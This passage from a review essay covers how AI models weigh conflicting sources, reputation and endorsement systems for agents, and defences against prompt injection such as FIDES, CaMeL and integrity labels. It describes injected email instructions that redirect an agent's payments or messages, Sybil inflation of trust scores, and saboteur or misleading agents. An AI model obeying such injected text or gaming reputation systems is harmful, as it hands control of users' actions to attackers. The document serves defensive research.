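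When the chosen source disagreed with everyone else, a bare claim had little effect on the six models' estimates. Adding a plausible description of the method moved the estimates most of the way towards the source, and valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics had about 74% of the additional effect of valid ones, while technical jargon from the wrong field had little effect. The models responded to text that resembled a competent analysis, even when its numbers were impossible.

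All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim by itself. In the thread, the five models with visible reasoning questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases, and often endorsed the source anyway. The comparison is a little unfair, because the review prompt asked for a statistical check and the models responded by criticising valid claims too. The models also lacked some of the relevant knowledge. In the marketing threads, where the flaw was a p-value too small for the study design to produce, the best model identified it only 23% of the time.

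### Whether models recognise copies

The results on copying seem to conflict. Schuster and colleagues gave models contradictory claims from a government agency and social media users, and varied how the users' claim appeared. When two users posted the same table separately, the models' preference shifted toward the users by an average of 34 points, enough for every model to side with them. Showing one user's table twice shifted the preference by 30 points, but putting both users' names on a single table shifted it by only 6.

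Repeating the text therefore mattered much more than adding a second witness. The models double counted by giving a copy almost the full weight of a second witness. Worse, they gave a second witness very little weight unless the text appeared again.

Zhang and colleagues found that models were far more sensitive to where reports came from. They told the models whether two speakers were passing on the same observation or two separate ones. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choice by only 2 points, and having a second speaker relay the same observation changed it by 6. Giving the second speaker a separate observation changed it by 59 points, compared with 75 for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol.

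The age of the models may explain part of the difference. Schuster and colleagues tested models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, and read their answers directly from the probabilities, without any reasoning. The tasks also differ. Zhang and colleagues state where each report came from, while a model that reads two identical tables has to infer that the second adds nothing. Even when the provenance is stated, the result depends on the set-up. In a second test that also varied the sources' records and the quality of their evidence, whether the sources were independent changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point.

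Telling a model to count each source only once is an obvious remedy, but it can discard good evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* gives the standard formula for k reports whose errors are normally distributed with equal variance and have a correlation of ρ with one another. They are worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reports. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. With a correlation of 1 they are worth one, and with a correlation of 0 all ten count in full.

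Counting a source's reports only once is therefore right only when they are perfect copies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) includes cases in which one source makes three reports with independent errors. In all 744 of these cases, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the answer that follows from using only the first report. That answer leaves out two useful reports.

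Source labels can also mislead in the other direction. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that separate outlets may coordinate on a false claim without copying one another, and so appear independent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing in the conversation authenticates that origin. Even a model that uses provenance well can therefore be misled when the provenance it receives is false or incomplete.

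### What prompting can improve

General instructions to be careful achieve little. In Learn2Discern, asking models to rate a site first raised the correlation between revisions and reliability only to 0.09. Telling models to combine old and new evidence in a Bayesian way also made them weigh sites better, but it made them abandon correct answers more often. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models were given two sources to summarise and had to ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the unreliable source still influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29% by GPT-4o and 24% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

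Asking a model for balance also does little to stop it making claims that some of its documents contradict. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how many claims in an answer some of the model's documents support and others contradict. A document counts as support if it backs part of a claim, so an answer that admits the disagreement gets a lower, better score. On 100 controversial questions, 51% of GPT-5.4 mini's claims had both supporting and contradicting documents. The most strongly worded request for balance reduced this to 50%, but raised Qwen3-32B's figure from 54% to 56%. The measure ignores reliability, so an answer that sides with a good source against a bad one gets the same score as one that does the opposite.

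More specific help works better. Pradhan and Goley gave models a checklist that named the exact statistical errors to look for. The table shows the checklist's effect on the SPI of a lone source.

| Model | Impossible statistics, before and after | Valid statistics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, 0.28 | 0.68, 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64, 0.19 | 0.72, 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.40, 0.52 |
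| GPT-5.4 | 0.48, 0.26 | 0.58, 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24, 0.36 | 0.24, 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65, 0.70 | 0.71, 0.81 |

The checklist prompt widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for all six models. Three models did lose some trust in valid statistics, but GPT-5.4 lost little, so Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that prompting produces "blanket skepticism" instead of discernment seems too harsh. The more serious limitation is that writing such a checklist requires knowing the errors in advance. A general request to verify the statistics clearly widened the gap for Opus 4.5, from 0.01 to 0.20, but did little for most of the other models.

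Zhang and colleagues got large gains by repeating each source's record, evidence and origin from the prompt before the question, then adding a rule for weighing them. The table shows how much swapping the records changed each model's choice, in percentage points.

| Model | Original prompt | Facts restated | Facts organised by source, with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
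| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 25.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 13.6 | 65.0 |

Organising the facts by source added little by itself, so most of the further gain came from the rule. This supports the idea that the 27-billion-parameter models had not used the records because they were hard to pick out in a story. The smallest model didn't respond, although the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins.

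Writing out the evidence also helps a model give a record its proper weight. Li and colleagues measured how many new coin tosses it took to balance 64 old ones. When nine models answered directly, it took between 20 and 53 if the prompt listed the old tosses individually, and between 9 and 151 if it gave only the totals. When three of the models reasoned before answering and wrote down the totals as they did so, it took between 58 and 67 in either format. A program that summarises a source's history for a model should therefore keep the number of past cases and have the model calculate with it.

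### What training can improve

Fine-tuning can reduce the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B so that its answer probabilities when a table appeared twice matched the original model's when the table appeared once. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the tests used government agencies and social media users. When a government agency's table conflicted with an unattributed one, repetition shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 points. Training, together with a prompt to consider credibility, cut this shift by 79%, to 9.6 points. The model kept 73% of its original preference for the agency.

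This is a large improvement, but it comes from one small model reading artificial tables. The training also rewards the model for ignoring repetition even when the repeated claim comes from a second observation. A model trained this way might underrate two witnesses who saw the same thing separately.

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to use the track records of other models, called peers. A model sees how several peers answered earlier questions, then uses their answers to a new one. The researchers first rewarded only correct final answers. To check whether the model had learned to rely on track records, they reversed the peers' behaviour in the test, so that the peer with the good record was wrong and the peer with the bad record was right. A model that relied on records should have done much worse. When peers showed their reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B's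 accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it had mostly judged the current answers and ignored the history.

Their remedy splits the task in two:

1. The model sees only the history, and names the most reliable peer.
2. It then sees the new question, the peers' answers and its own assessment of them, but not the history.

Rewarding the model for naming the right peer in the first step raised its accuracy on the maths problems from 86.5% to 100%. When the researchers gave the same reward without splitting the task, accuracy fell to 75.7%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers. The test probably had only 37 problems, since the scores are all multiples of 1/37, but the differences are large.

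The two steps also help larger models without extra training. The next table covers difficult science questions on which three of the four peers gave wrong answers. None of the peers gave reasoning, and only Qwen 3-4B had extra training.

| Model | No peers | Peers without records | Records judged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 55.0% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
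| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

The test had only 40 questions, so each is worth 2.5 points and the smaller differences mean little. Records were also unusually useful in this set-up because the fourth peer was always right. When the peers were ordinary models making honest mistakes, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 85.0%.

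When Zhou and colleagues repeated the reversal test with the two-step method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%. The drop confirms that the model was now relying more on the records, but it also means that a peer could build up a good record and then exploit it, as the XZ attacker did.

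## Can AI agents judge one another by records and endorsements?

Zhou and colleagues gave their models a complete history of how other models had answered earlier questions. An AI agent that hires a stranger online, for example to translate a contract, rarely has such a history, so someone else has to keep the record or vouch for the stranger. Researchers and companies are therefore adapting webs of trust, link-based scores and reputation systems for agents.

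### Credentials and scores for particular skills

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, compares several ways for an agent to show that it can do a job. The agent could point to a tamper-proof ledger of its completed tasks, with the cost and quality of each, but it could inflate that record by accepting only easy tasks. The researchers therefore suggest a web of trust in which other parties sign credentials for particular skills. Before delegating the translation of a legal document, an agent would look for a credential in legal translation from an issuer it respects.

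Such a credential expresses functional trust, whereas a PGP signature only identifies a key's owner. The hiring agent still needs referral trust in the issuer. Agent A also needs referral trust when it hires B and B passes part of the work to C. A may have no contract with C, so Tomašev and colleagues want B to check C's work and send A a signed report. A must then trust B's checking, which a third party could certify.

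They would also give agents with good reputations more freedom and less oversight. That saves effort, but it would help a patient attacker like the one behind XZ.

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) adapts PageRank to keep reputation within the subject where it was earned. Each agent has a list of 384 numbers instead of one score, and the text of each exchange between agents determines which part of a reputation passes along. Suppose there were only two subjects, and a hospital's agent had a reputation of 0.8 in medicine and 0.1 in finance. It could pass on up to 0.8 in medicine to an agent it hired for a diagnosis, but only up to 0.1 in finance to a bookkeeper. This enforces Jøsang's condition that the purpose of trust stay the same, although hiring an agent doesn't show that it did the job well.

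Seliuchenko tested the method on 50 agents in eight fields. Across ten queries, 78% of the top five results came from the right field. This figure stayed the same when two malicious finance agents boosted each other and contacted popular agents, fell to 74% when two medical agents did much the same, and rose to 80% with a ring of five finance agents.

Those figures are weak evidence about fraud, because a result counts as correct if the agent works in the right field, however bad or dishonest it is. A fake doctor among the top results for a medical query would count as a success. The malicious agents ranked in the bottom 30%, which is more reassuring, but there were very few of them.

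### Signed descriptions and public registries

The systems already in use mostly deal with identity. In April 2025, Google published A2A, a protocol that agents from different companies use to exchange tasks, and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, which describes its skills and how to connect to it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that version 1.0, the first stable specification, introduced signed cards.

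A signed card only identifies its issuer. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, warns that operators still have to decide which cards to trust and which agents their own may contact. Signing is optional. According to Lumar's *A2A agent card*, the documentation for a checking tool, the tool accepts unsigned cards but warns about cards signed with a test key from a published standard, since anyone can look up the private key.

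ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, has been live since January 2026 and has three registries (Xiong, Li and colleagues, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026). The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file describing it. The reputation registry stores ratings, and the validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The validation registry would be the most useful for judging competence, but it held almost nothing, so *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves it out.

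Counts of registered agents vary widely. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* puts the total at about 200,000 across more than 23 blockchains, while a counter in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) shows 1,172,447 registrations. Neither total is a good measure of use. In an early count of about 34,000 agents, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that 95% had no clients. Owners had registered about 60% of them in batches.

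Anyone can rate an agent from 0 to 100. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that on three blockchains, more than 98% of feedback records contain neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. If a user trusts agents that score at least 90, a single perfect rating can lift the median rated agent over that threshold. Under the Beta formula, an agent with one perfect rating and no others would score only 0.67 out of 1. *AgentValve* instead proposes limiting how much trust honest agents extend to a whole region of the network, so that false identities inside the region can't raise the total, much as in the maximum-flow rules for PGP keys.

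### NostrAgent's trust formula

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, describe a prototype that needs no central registry. Agents publish signed endorsements through Nostr, a network of relay servers. Each endorsement covers one capability and states a confidence between 0 and 1. To score a chain of endorsements, the program multiplies the confidences and then halves the result for every step. It ignores chains of more than four steps, and combines the rest as if they were independent:

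trust = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of the separate chains.

Larsen and Moghaddam's formula gives the figures in this example, which they don't discuss. Suppose Alice's agent trusts an introducer at 0.9, and the introducer endorses a target with full confidence. The chain has two steps, so the target scores 0.5² × 0.9 = 0.225. Now suppose the introducer instead invents ten intermediaries, endorses each one fully and has each endorse the target fully. Each chain has three steps and scores 0.5³ × 0.9 = 0.1125. Together the ten chains give the target a score of 1 − (1 − 0.1125)¹⁰, or about 0.70.

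| What the introducer does | Chains to the target | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the target directly | 1 of two steps | 0.225 |
| Invents ten intermediaries | 10 of three steps | 0.70 |
| Also has the ten endorse one another | 10 of three steps, 90 of four steps | 0.998 |

The introducer's own score is only 0.45, so the target becomes more trusted than the one real agent vouching for it. If the formula counted the shared link from Alice's agent to the introducer only once, ten intermediaries would give the target a score of about 0.42, and adding more could not raise it above 0.45.

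Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that shared links always inflate the result, but reply that the error is at most 1/16 for two chains of two steps that share one step. The formula gives such a pair up to 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, when the correct figure is 0.375. This bound does not cover longer chains or more than two chains. With ten invented intermediaries, the error is about 0.27, more than four times as large.

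Their other defence is to charge 1,000 satoshis (0.00001 bitcoin) for each identity. If a bitcoin is worth $100,000, ten intermediaries would cost $10. In their test, five false identities costing 5,000 satoshis in total reached a trust score of 0.48. They accurately describe the charge as a deterrent, not as formal resistance to Sybil attacks. Endorsements are free, so an attacker could use the same ten intermediaries to promote one target after another.

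The method also slows down sharply as the network grows, because it has to trace every chain. One query took 3 milliseconds in a test network of 100 agents and 2.4 seconds in one of 500.

### Finding a saboteur

Even an accurate reputation helps only if agents act on it. In October 2026, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues tested this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* with negotiations among five language-model agents. The agents had up to 15 rounds to agree on a project, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent was secretly trying to make the talks fail. Every game had at least one deal that would have satisfied the four honest agents, whose votes were enough to pass it.

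The same five agents played 20 games in a row. After each game, they counted one another's helpful and unhelpful actions, and a program turned the counts into Beta reputation scores. In games where two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, the agents rated the saboteur below everyone else in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments.

The table shows how often the agents reached a deal. In some games they received only the scores, while in others they also received instructions on how to use them in proposals and votes. As a control, the researchers gave some agents random scores with the same instructions.

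| Model and number of hard bargainers | No scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions | Random scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two | 41.5% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one | 45.5% | 35.5% | 68.5% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two | 47.0% | 53.0% | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one | 36.5% | 45.0% | 46.0% | 33.5% |

Scores alone never produced a statistically significant improvement. When instructions were added to the scores, Grok's agreement rate rose by 23 points in the games with one hard bargainer. Some of that rise may have come from the instructions themselves, since the rate also rose by 10 points when the scores were random, though that smaller rise could be due to chance.

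Sarker and colleagues tested whether the scores Grok had formed without instructions were already good enough by replaying them with instructions. The agreement rate rose from 35.5% to 66%. The scores had already shown whom to distrust, but the agents had not used them, like the models that could name the better of two sources and then ignored its record. In one game, an agent rejected a deal because it predicted that the distrusted party would reject it too, although the remaining votes could have passed it.

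The scores would also have done little to distinguish the saboteur from a newcomer, which starts at 0.5. The saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 because the agents reported far more good behaviour by honest parties than bad behaviour by the saboteur.

### Routing work around bad agents

Reputation made a much bigger difference when a program used it directly to decide who received messages. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) describes RAPS, a system in which each agent keeps three Beta ratings of every other agent it deals with. The first covers the quality of the other agent's work as seen first-hand, the second covers its honesty as a witness, and the third combines first-hand evidence with witnesses' reports. An agent accepts a report if the witness has earned its trust or if the report is close to what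 it already believes, and gives the report less weight than first-hand evidence.

The researchers added agents with instructions to give misleading reasoning, and tested the group on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Honest agents | Misleading agents | Accuracy without reputation | Accuracy with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
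| 3 | 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

When three of the five agents were misleading, reputation kept the group's score from collapsing. The group scored the same as a single agent that reasoned step by step, so working together no longer helped, but it did no harm. The test favors the method, however, because the raters could often spot a wrong answer without any history. They ran on the same model as the agents they rated, and that model could answer more than 80% of the questions by itself. An agent usually hires a specialist because it can't judge the work that well.

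*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cairn, a public service where agents look up a tool, website or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn combines all the ratings into a Beta score and pulls it towards 0.5 when there is little evidence, so a single perfect rating gives 0.54. A rating loses half its weight every three days, compared with every 30 days in the shared-memory system. By Cairn's formula, an agent that earned one perfect rating a day would never score above about 0.72.

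In simulations, Cairn worked well as long as most raters were honest. When agents that rated everyone else at zero approached half the population, it began to classify nearly all the honest agents as untrustworthy. RAPS kept working even with a dishonest majority because each honest agent relied mainly on its own observations. However, its attackers were instructed only to give misleading answers, so the two tests are not directly comparable.

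Avoiding badly rated agents also backfired. Cairn identified persistent liars perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00, when its simulated users chose partners at random, but F1 fell to 0.07 when they used only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and sufficient confidence. Nobody was using the suspected liars, so the old evidence against them faded and no new evidence replaced it. A system that discounts old evidence quickly therefore has to keep testing the agents it rates badly, preferably on tasks where failure does little harm.

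Chard and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A language model rated three comments from each of 5,000 active agents. Its ratings had almost no correlation (0.02) with karma, the platform's measure of popularity. Agents with low ratings had a median karma of 117, and those with high ratings had a median of 116. Three comments are a small sample, which weakens any correlation, but karma was still a poor guide to the model's ratings.

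### Copied identities and replaced models

Reputation systems for people assume that a name belongs to one person whose abilities change slowly. But an agent's owner can start a thousand copies of it, each with its own key. This makes false witnesses easy to produce, and it also scatters genuine evidence across separate identities. *Trustless Agents Plus* describes an agent that its author runs on three blockchains, where it has three identities and three separate reputations. If copies are identical, a good result from one is evidence about all of them, so a user should combine their records. To do that safely, the user needs proof that they are the same agent.

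Conversely, one identity can cover different agents over time. ERC-8004 identities are tokens that owners can transfer, so a buyer could acquire a good record along with the token. Even without a sale, the owner can replace the model behind an agent. NostrAgent is designed to preserve endorsements when an agent changes its key, which protects an honest owner whose key has been stolen. But an endorsement identifies only the endorser, the agent and the capability, not the model the agent was using when it earned the endorsement.

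Replacing an agent's model can change its behaviour drastically, even if the owner means well. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-6 Sol relied on sources' records far more than GPT-5.4 did. That happened to be an improvement, but the old model's record would have been a poor guide to the new one whether it was better or worse.

Time decay deals with this only after the fact. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that answered correctly for a while and then always gave wrong answers, and Cairn caught 95% of them within the simulated period. A switch to a slightly worse model would take longer to detect. Attaching each record to a particular model version would help more, if someone can verify the version. But every upgrade would then make the agent a newcomer, with the disadvantages that Friedman and Resnick describe. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the old record but discount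 it heavily until new results arrive.

### Raters that make the same mistakes

People who rate a restaurant have different tastes and blind spots, but a thousand agents may run on the same model. If that model has learned a false claim, an honest agent will state it and honest raters will approve. By the formula for correlated reports, 100 raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much information as two independent raters. Raters built on different models should provide more, but they may have learned the same errors from similar training data. When Chard and colleagues had Claude Sonnet rate 3,306 of the Moltbook comments again, its ratings correlated at 0.85 with those of the original judge, a Gemma model. This could mean that both judged well or that they shared biases.

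Raters don't always overlook faults in agents built on their own model. Sarker and colleagues tested saboteurs that ran on a different model from the other negotiators. In the games with one hard bargainer, Gemini agents detected a Grok saboteur 6.5 points less often than a Gemini saboteur. Grok agents also found the Grok saboteur harder to detect. The saboteur's skill seems to have mattered more than whether it shared a model with its judges.

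A rater that reads an agent's work can also be swayed by what it reads. Cairn's automatic rater sees an excerpt of whatever a tool returned, and a short phrase planted there could raise the rating. The rater is instructed to give any such attempt a zero. On Moltbook, the judge caught 18 attempts, but a successful one would have appeared as a good rating. An agent can also win a rater over without planting instructions, for example with statistics that look plausible but are impossible, like those Pradhan and Goley tested.

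Blockchains can preserve a record but can't determine whether an agent's reasoning was correct, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*. The safest ratings are based on results that a rater can check without relying on the agent's account, such as whether a program passes tests that the agent did not write.

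## What changes when an agent reads untrusted text?

A dishonest member of Epinions or PGP's web of trust can do little except lie, which does harm only if somebody believes the lie. An AI agent that reads a dishonest email may also follow instructions in it. If the agent can send messages or make payments for its user, the email's sender may gain control of those actions without convincing anyone of anything.

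In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material that an AI system reads, so that the system obeys it as an instruction. This is possible because a language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and outside material, such as an email, as one continuous text. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) explain in *Origin Is All You Need* that a standard model calculates how strongly words should affect one another from their content alone, without using their source. The model therefore has to guess from the wording which sentences are instructions, and an attacker can word text so that the model mistakes it for one.

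Being right about facts doesn't entitle a source to give orders. Alice may have both functional and referral trust in a garage, but neither allows the garage to spend her money. For that, the garage needs authority, which is the right to have the agent act on its instructions and has to come from Alice. She can delegate some of her authority. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe. The recipe's steps then carry the user's authority, but only for that task.

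### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by origin. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions. Tool results, file attachments, images and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model must treat any instructions in them as "information rather than instructions to follow". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* places this ranking, called the Chain of Command, at the core of the *Model Spec*.

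Users and developers can delegate authority to untrusted text. In one example, a developer tells a shop's assistant to follow a customer's written preferences on style but not on substance. The preferences ask for a thank-you at the end of each reply and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should say thank you but refuse the discount.

Delegation can also be implicit. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's own instruction files. OpenAI tells the model to ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low risk, and ask the user about those that may be intended but could have serious side effects. An instruction file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. OpenAI clarified its guidance on implicit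 authority in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, which list no change to it in later updates, the latest from August 2026.

Anthropic publishes a similar document for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) names three kinds of "principals" for Claude to help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. The sender of an email is none of these, so an instruction in the email is information about what the sender wants and has no authority of its own. The document generally favors good judgement over strict rules, but accepts that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate.

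Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Zhang, Huang and Gu try to build the ranking into the model itself. The application tags every word as coming from the developer, the assistant's earlier output, the user or an outside source. They then train the model to give outside text little influence over what the assistant writes. Attacks almost never succeeded on four test sets, and the model stayed about as useful as the original. But the model learns this behaviour from examples, so a low failure rate doesn't guarantee that it will resist every attack.

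### How integrity labels work

A stricter approach takes the decision away from the model and gives it to an ordinary program. The program attaches an integrity label to each piece of data, a mark stating how far its origin is trusted, and carries the label along as the agent uses the data:

1. The program labels data by source when it arrives. Alice's request is trusted, and an email from outside is untrusted.
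2. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest label among them. A summary of nine trusted files and one untrusted email is untrusted.
3. A policy sets the lowest label that each action accepts. A search of Alice's inbox might accept any label, while a payment requires trusted data.
4. Before each action, the program checks the label of its details and of the text that led the model to choose it. If either label is too low, the program refuses.

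An email's wording can't affect this check, because the program uses only the label. Raising a label takes a separate, deliberate step, such as asking Alice to confirm the payment. If the program asks her too often, she may start approving everything without reading it.

Secrecy labels work the same way in the opposite direction, so anything derived from a secret is also secret. Computer scientists call this method information-flow control. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces it to security research from the 1970s and concludes from that research that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content.

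### One email under both schemes

Discounting, by contrast, treats trust as a matter of degree, and further reports can raise it. Suppose Alice has asked her agent to pay for a repair, and an email in the garage's name gives a new bank account. The agent's opinion of the sender is (0.8, 0, 0.2), and the email expresses no doubt about the account. With a base rate of 0.5, subjective logic gives a probability of 0.90 that the account is right. More emails then arrive from senders that the agent trusts equally and treats as independent.

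| Emails naming the new account | Probability that it is right | Integrity label | Payment under the label policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | untrusted | refused |
| 3 | 0.96 | untrusted | refused |
| 10 | 0.99 | untrusted | refused |

An agent that paid whenever the probability reached 0.95 would refuse after one email but pay after three, and an attacker can send three almost as easily as one. Under the lowest-label rule, extra emails make no difference.

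The rule also blocks the payment if the garage really has changed banks and ten honest people confirm it. The label doesn't show whether the account is right, so if the agent asks Alice to decide, the probability is still useful to her. Discounting doesn't apply to the words "pay today", because they are neither true nor false, and an opinion in subjective logic must be about something that is true or false.

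Permission can be graded too. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) object that an agent's permissions usually stay fixed while its trustworthiness changes with what it reads. They propose multiplying trust in the agent's beliefs by trust in its plan, then dividing by the risk of the action. The agent acts if the ratio is high, asks the user if it is middling, and is blocked if it is low. If both kinds of trust are 0.9, an action with a risk of 0.3 has a ratio of 2.7. An action with a risk of 0.9 has a ratio of 0.9, which is below 1, so the risk outweighs the trust. This suits small payments better than a flat ban. But if extra emails can raise trust in the agent's beliefs, they also raise the ratio.

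### FIDES and CaMeL

Two systems from 2025 established the basic approach to using labels in AI agents, and both build on Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, which goes instead to a quarantined model that can't call tools.

In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside data. The program determines which tools the agent calls, and labels limit what data can go into each call.

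*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model plan one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data, so its context stays trusted. If it needs information from the variable, the quarantined model extracts the answer in a fixed format.

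In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to a stranger. A filter might spot this instruction, but it isn't certain to. FIDES treats the email as untrusted and prevents the planner from sending anything to an outside address while the email is in its context.

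With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents against prompt injection. When no policies were enforced, attacks succeeded against every design, including FIDES. With its policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. With the policy checks switched off, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

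### Results from 2026

Later tests found that security reduces usefulness more than earlier results suggested. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that FIDES completes only about 25% of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with Costa and colleagues' finding that FIDES with o1 came close to a human's choices. These figures probably depend heavily on the model and on how strict the policies are.

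Several newer systems try to recover usefulness with finer rules. Wang and colleagues' AuthGraph makes a plan from only the user's request and the list of tools, then compares that plan with what the agent does. The plan specifies where each important detail may come from. If a hotel listing contains a flight code, the agent can't use it to book a flight, because flight codes must come from the flight search. AuthGraph doesn't address attacks that tamper with the flight search itself.

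Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, sets separate rules for each detail of an action. An error log may supply the name of the file that failed, once trusted code has checked it, but it can't determine which database command runs or mark a change as approved. Santos-Grueiro calls it "authority laundering" when evidence gains this kind of control over an action. *APPA* (2026) focuses on helping an agent find a permitted way to continue after a refusal.

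| System | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthGraph with GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 1%, down from 40% | 76% |
| AuthGraph | AgentDyn, with more open-ended tasks | 2%, down from 39% | 51% |
| APPA, three models | AgentThreatBench | 0 of 720 | 64% to 77% |
| Santos-Grueiro's system | 400 coding tasks | no unauthorised actions | 58% |
| Garby and colleagues' agent | AgentDojo banking | 2 of 1,296 | about as many as CaMeL without its checks |

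The attack success rates are low, but the researchers chose which attacks to test. Zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%, and a real attacker can keep looking for a weakness that the test didn't cover. The success rates of around 40% without defenses may also be out of date for the best models, since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Protecting agents from attacks still makes them much less useful. In the APPA experiments, agents with open policies completed at least 90% of tasks, but between 30% and 39.5% of attacks succeeded. How a system handles refusals seems to matter as much as what it refuses. Under one of the two sets of prompts, APPA's agents completed 69% to 77% of tasks with no successful attack, compared with 36% to 45% for one version of FIDES. On a second benchmark of long office tasks, removing APPA's recovery plans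 cut one agent's completion rate to 35%.

### Labels that spread too far

Under the lowest-label rule, an agent's context is more likely to be labeled untrusted the longer a session runs, a problem researchers call label creep. Suppose each tool result has an independent 10% chance of being untrusted. After 20 results, the chance that the agent has read nothing untrusted is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In the other 88% of sessions, a strict system with one label for the whole context would refuse every sensitive action from then on.

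Hiding data in variables, as FIDES does, delays the problem but can't always prevent it. If Alice asks her agent to complete today's tasks from her to-do list, the agent has to read the list to know what to do. Separate rules for each detail help more, but somebody has to write them for every tool. Qu and colleagues think this becomes impractical when an agent can choose from many tools made by strangers.

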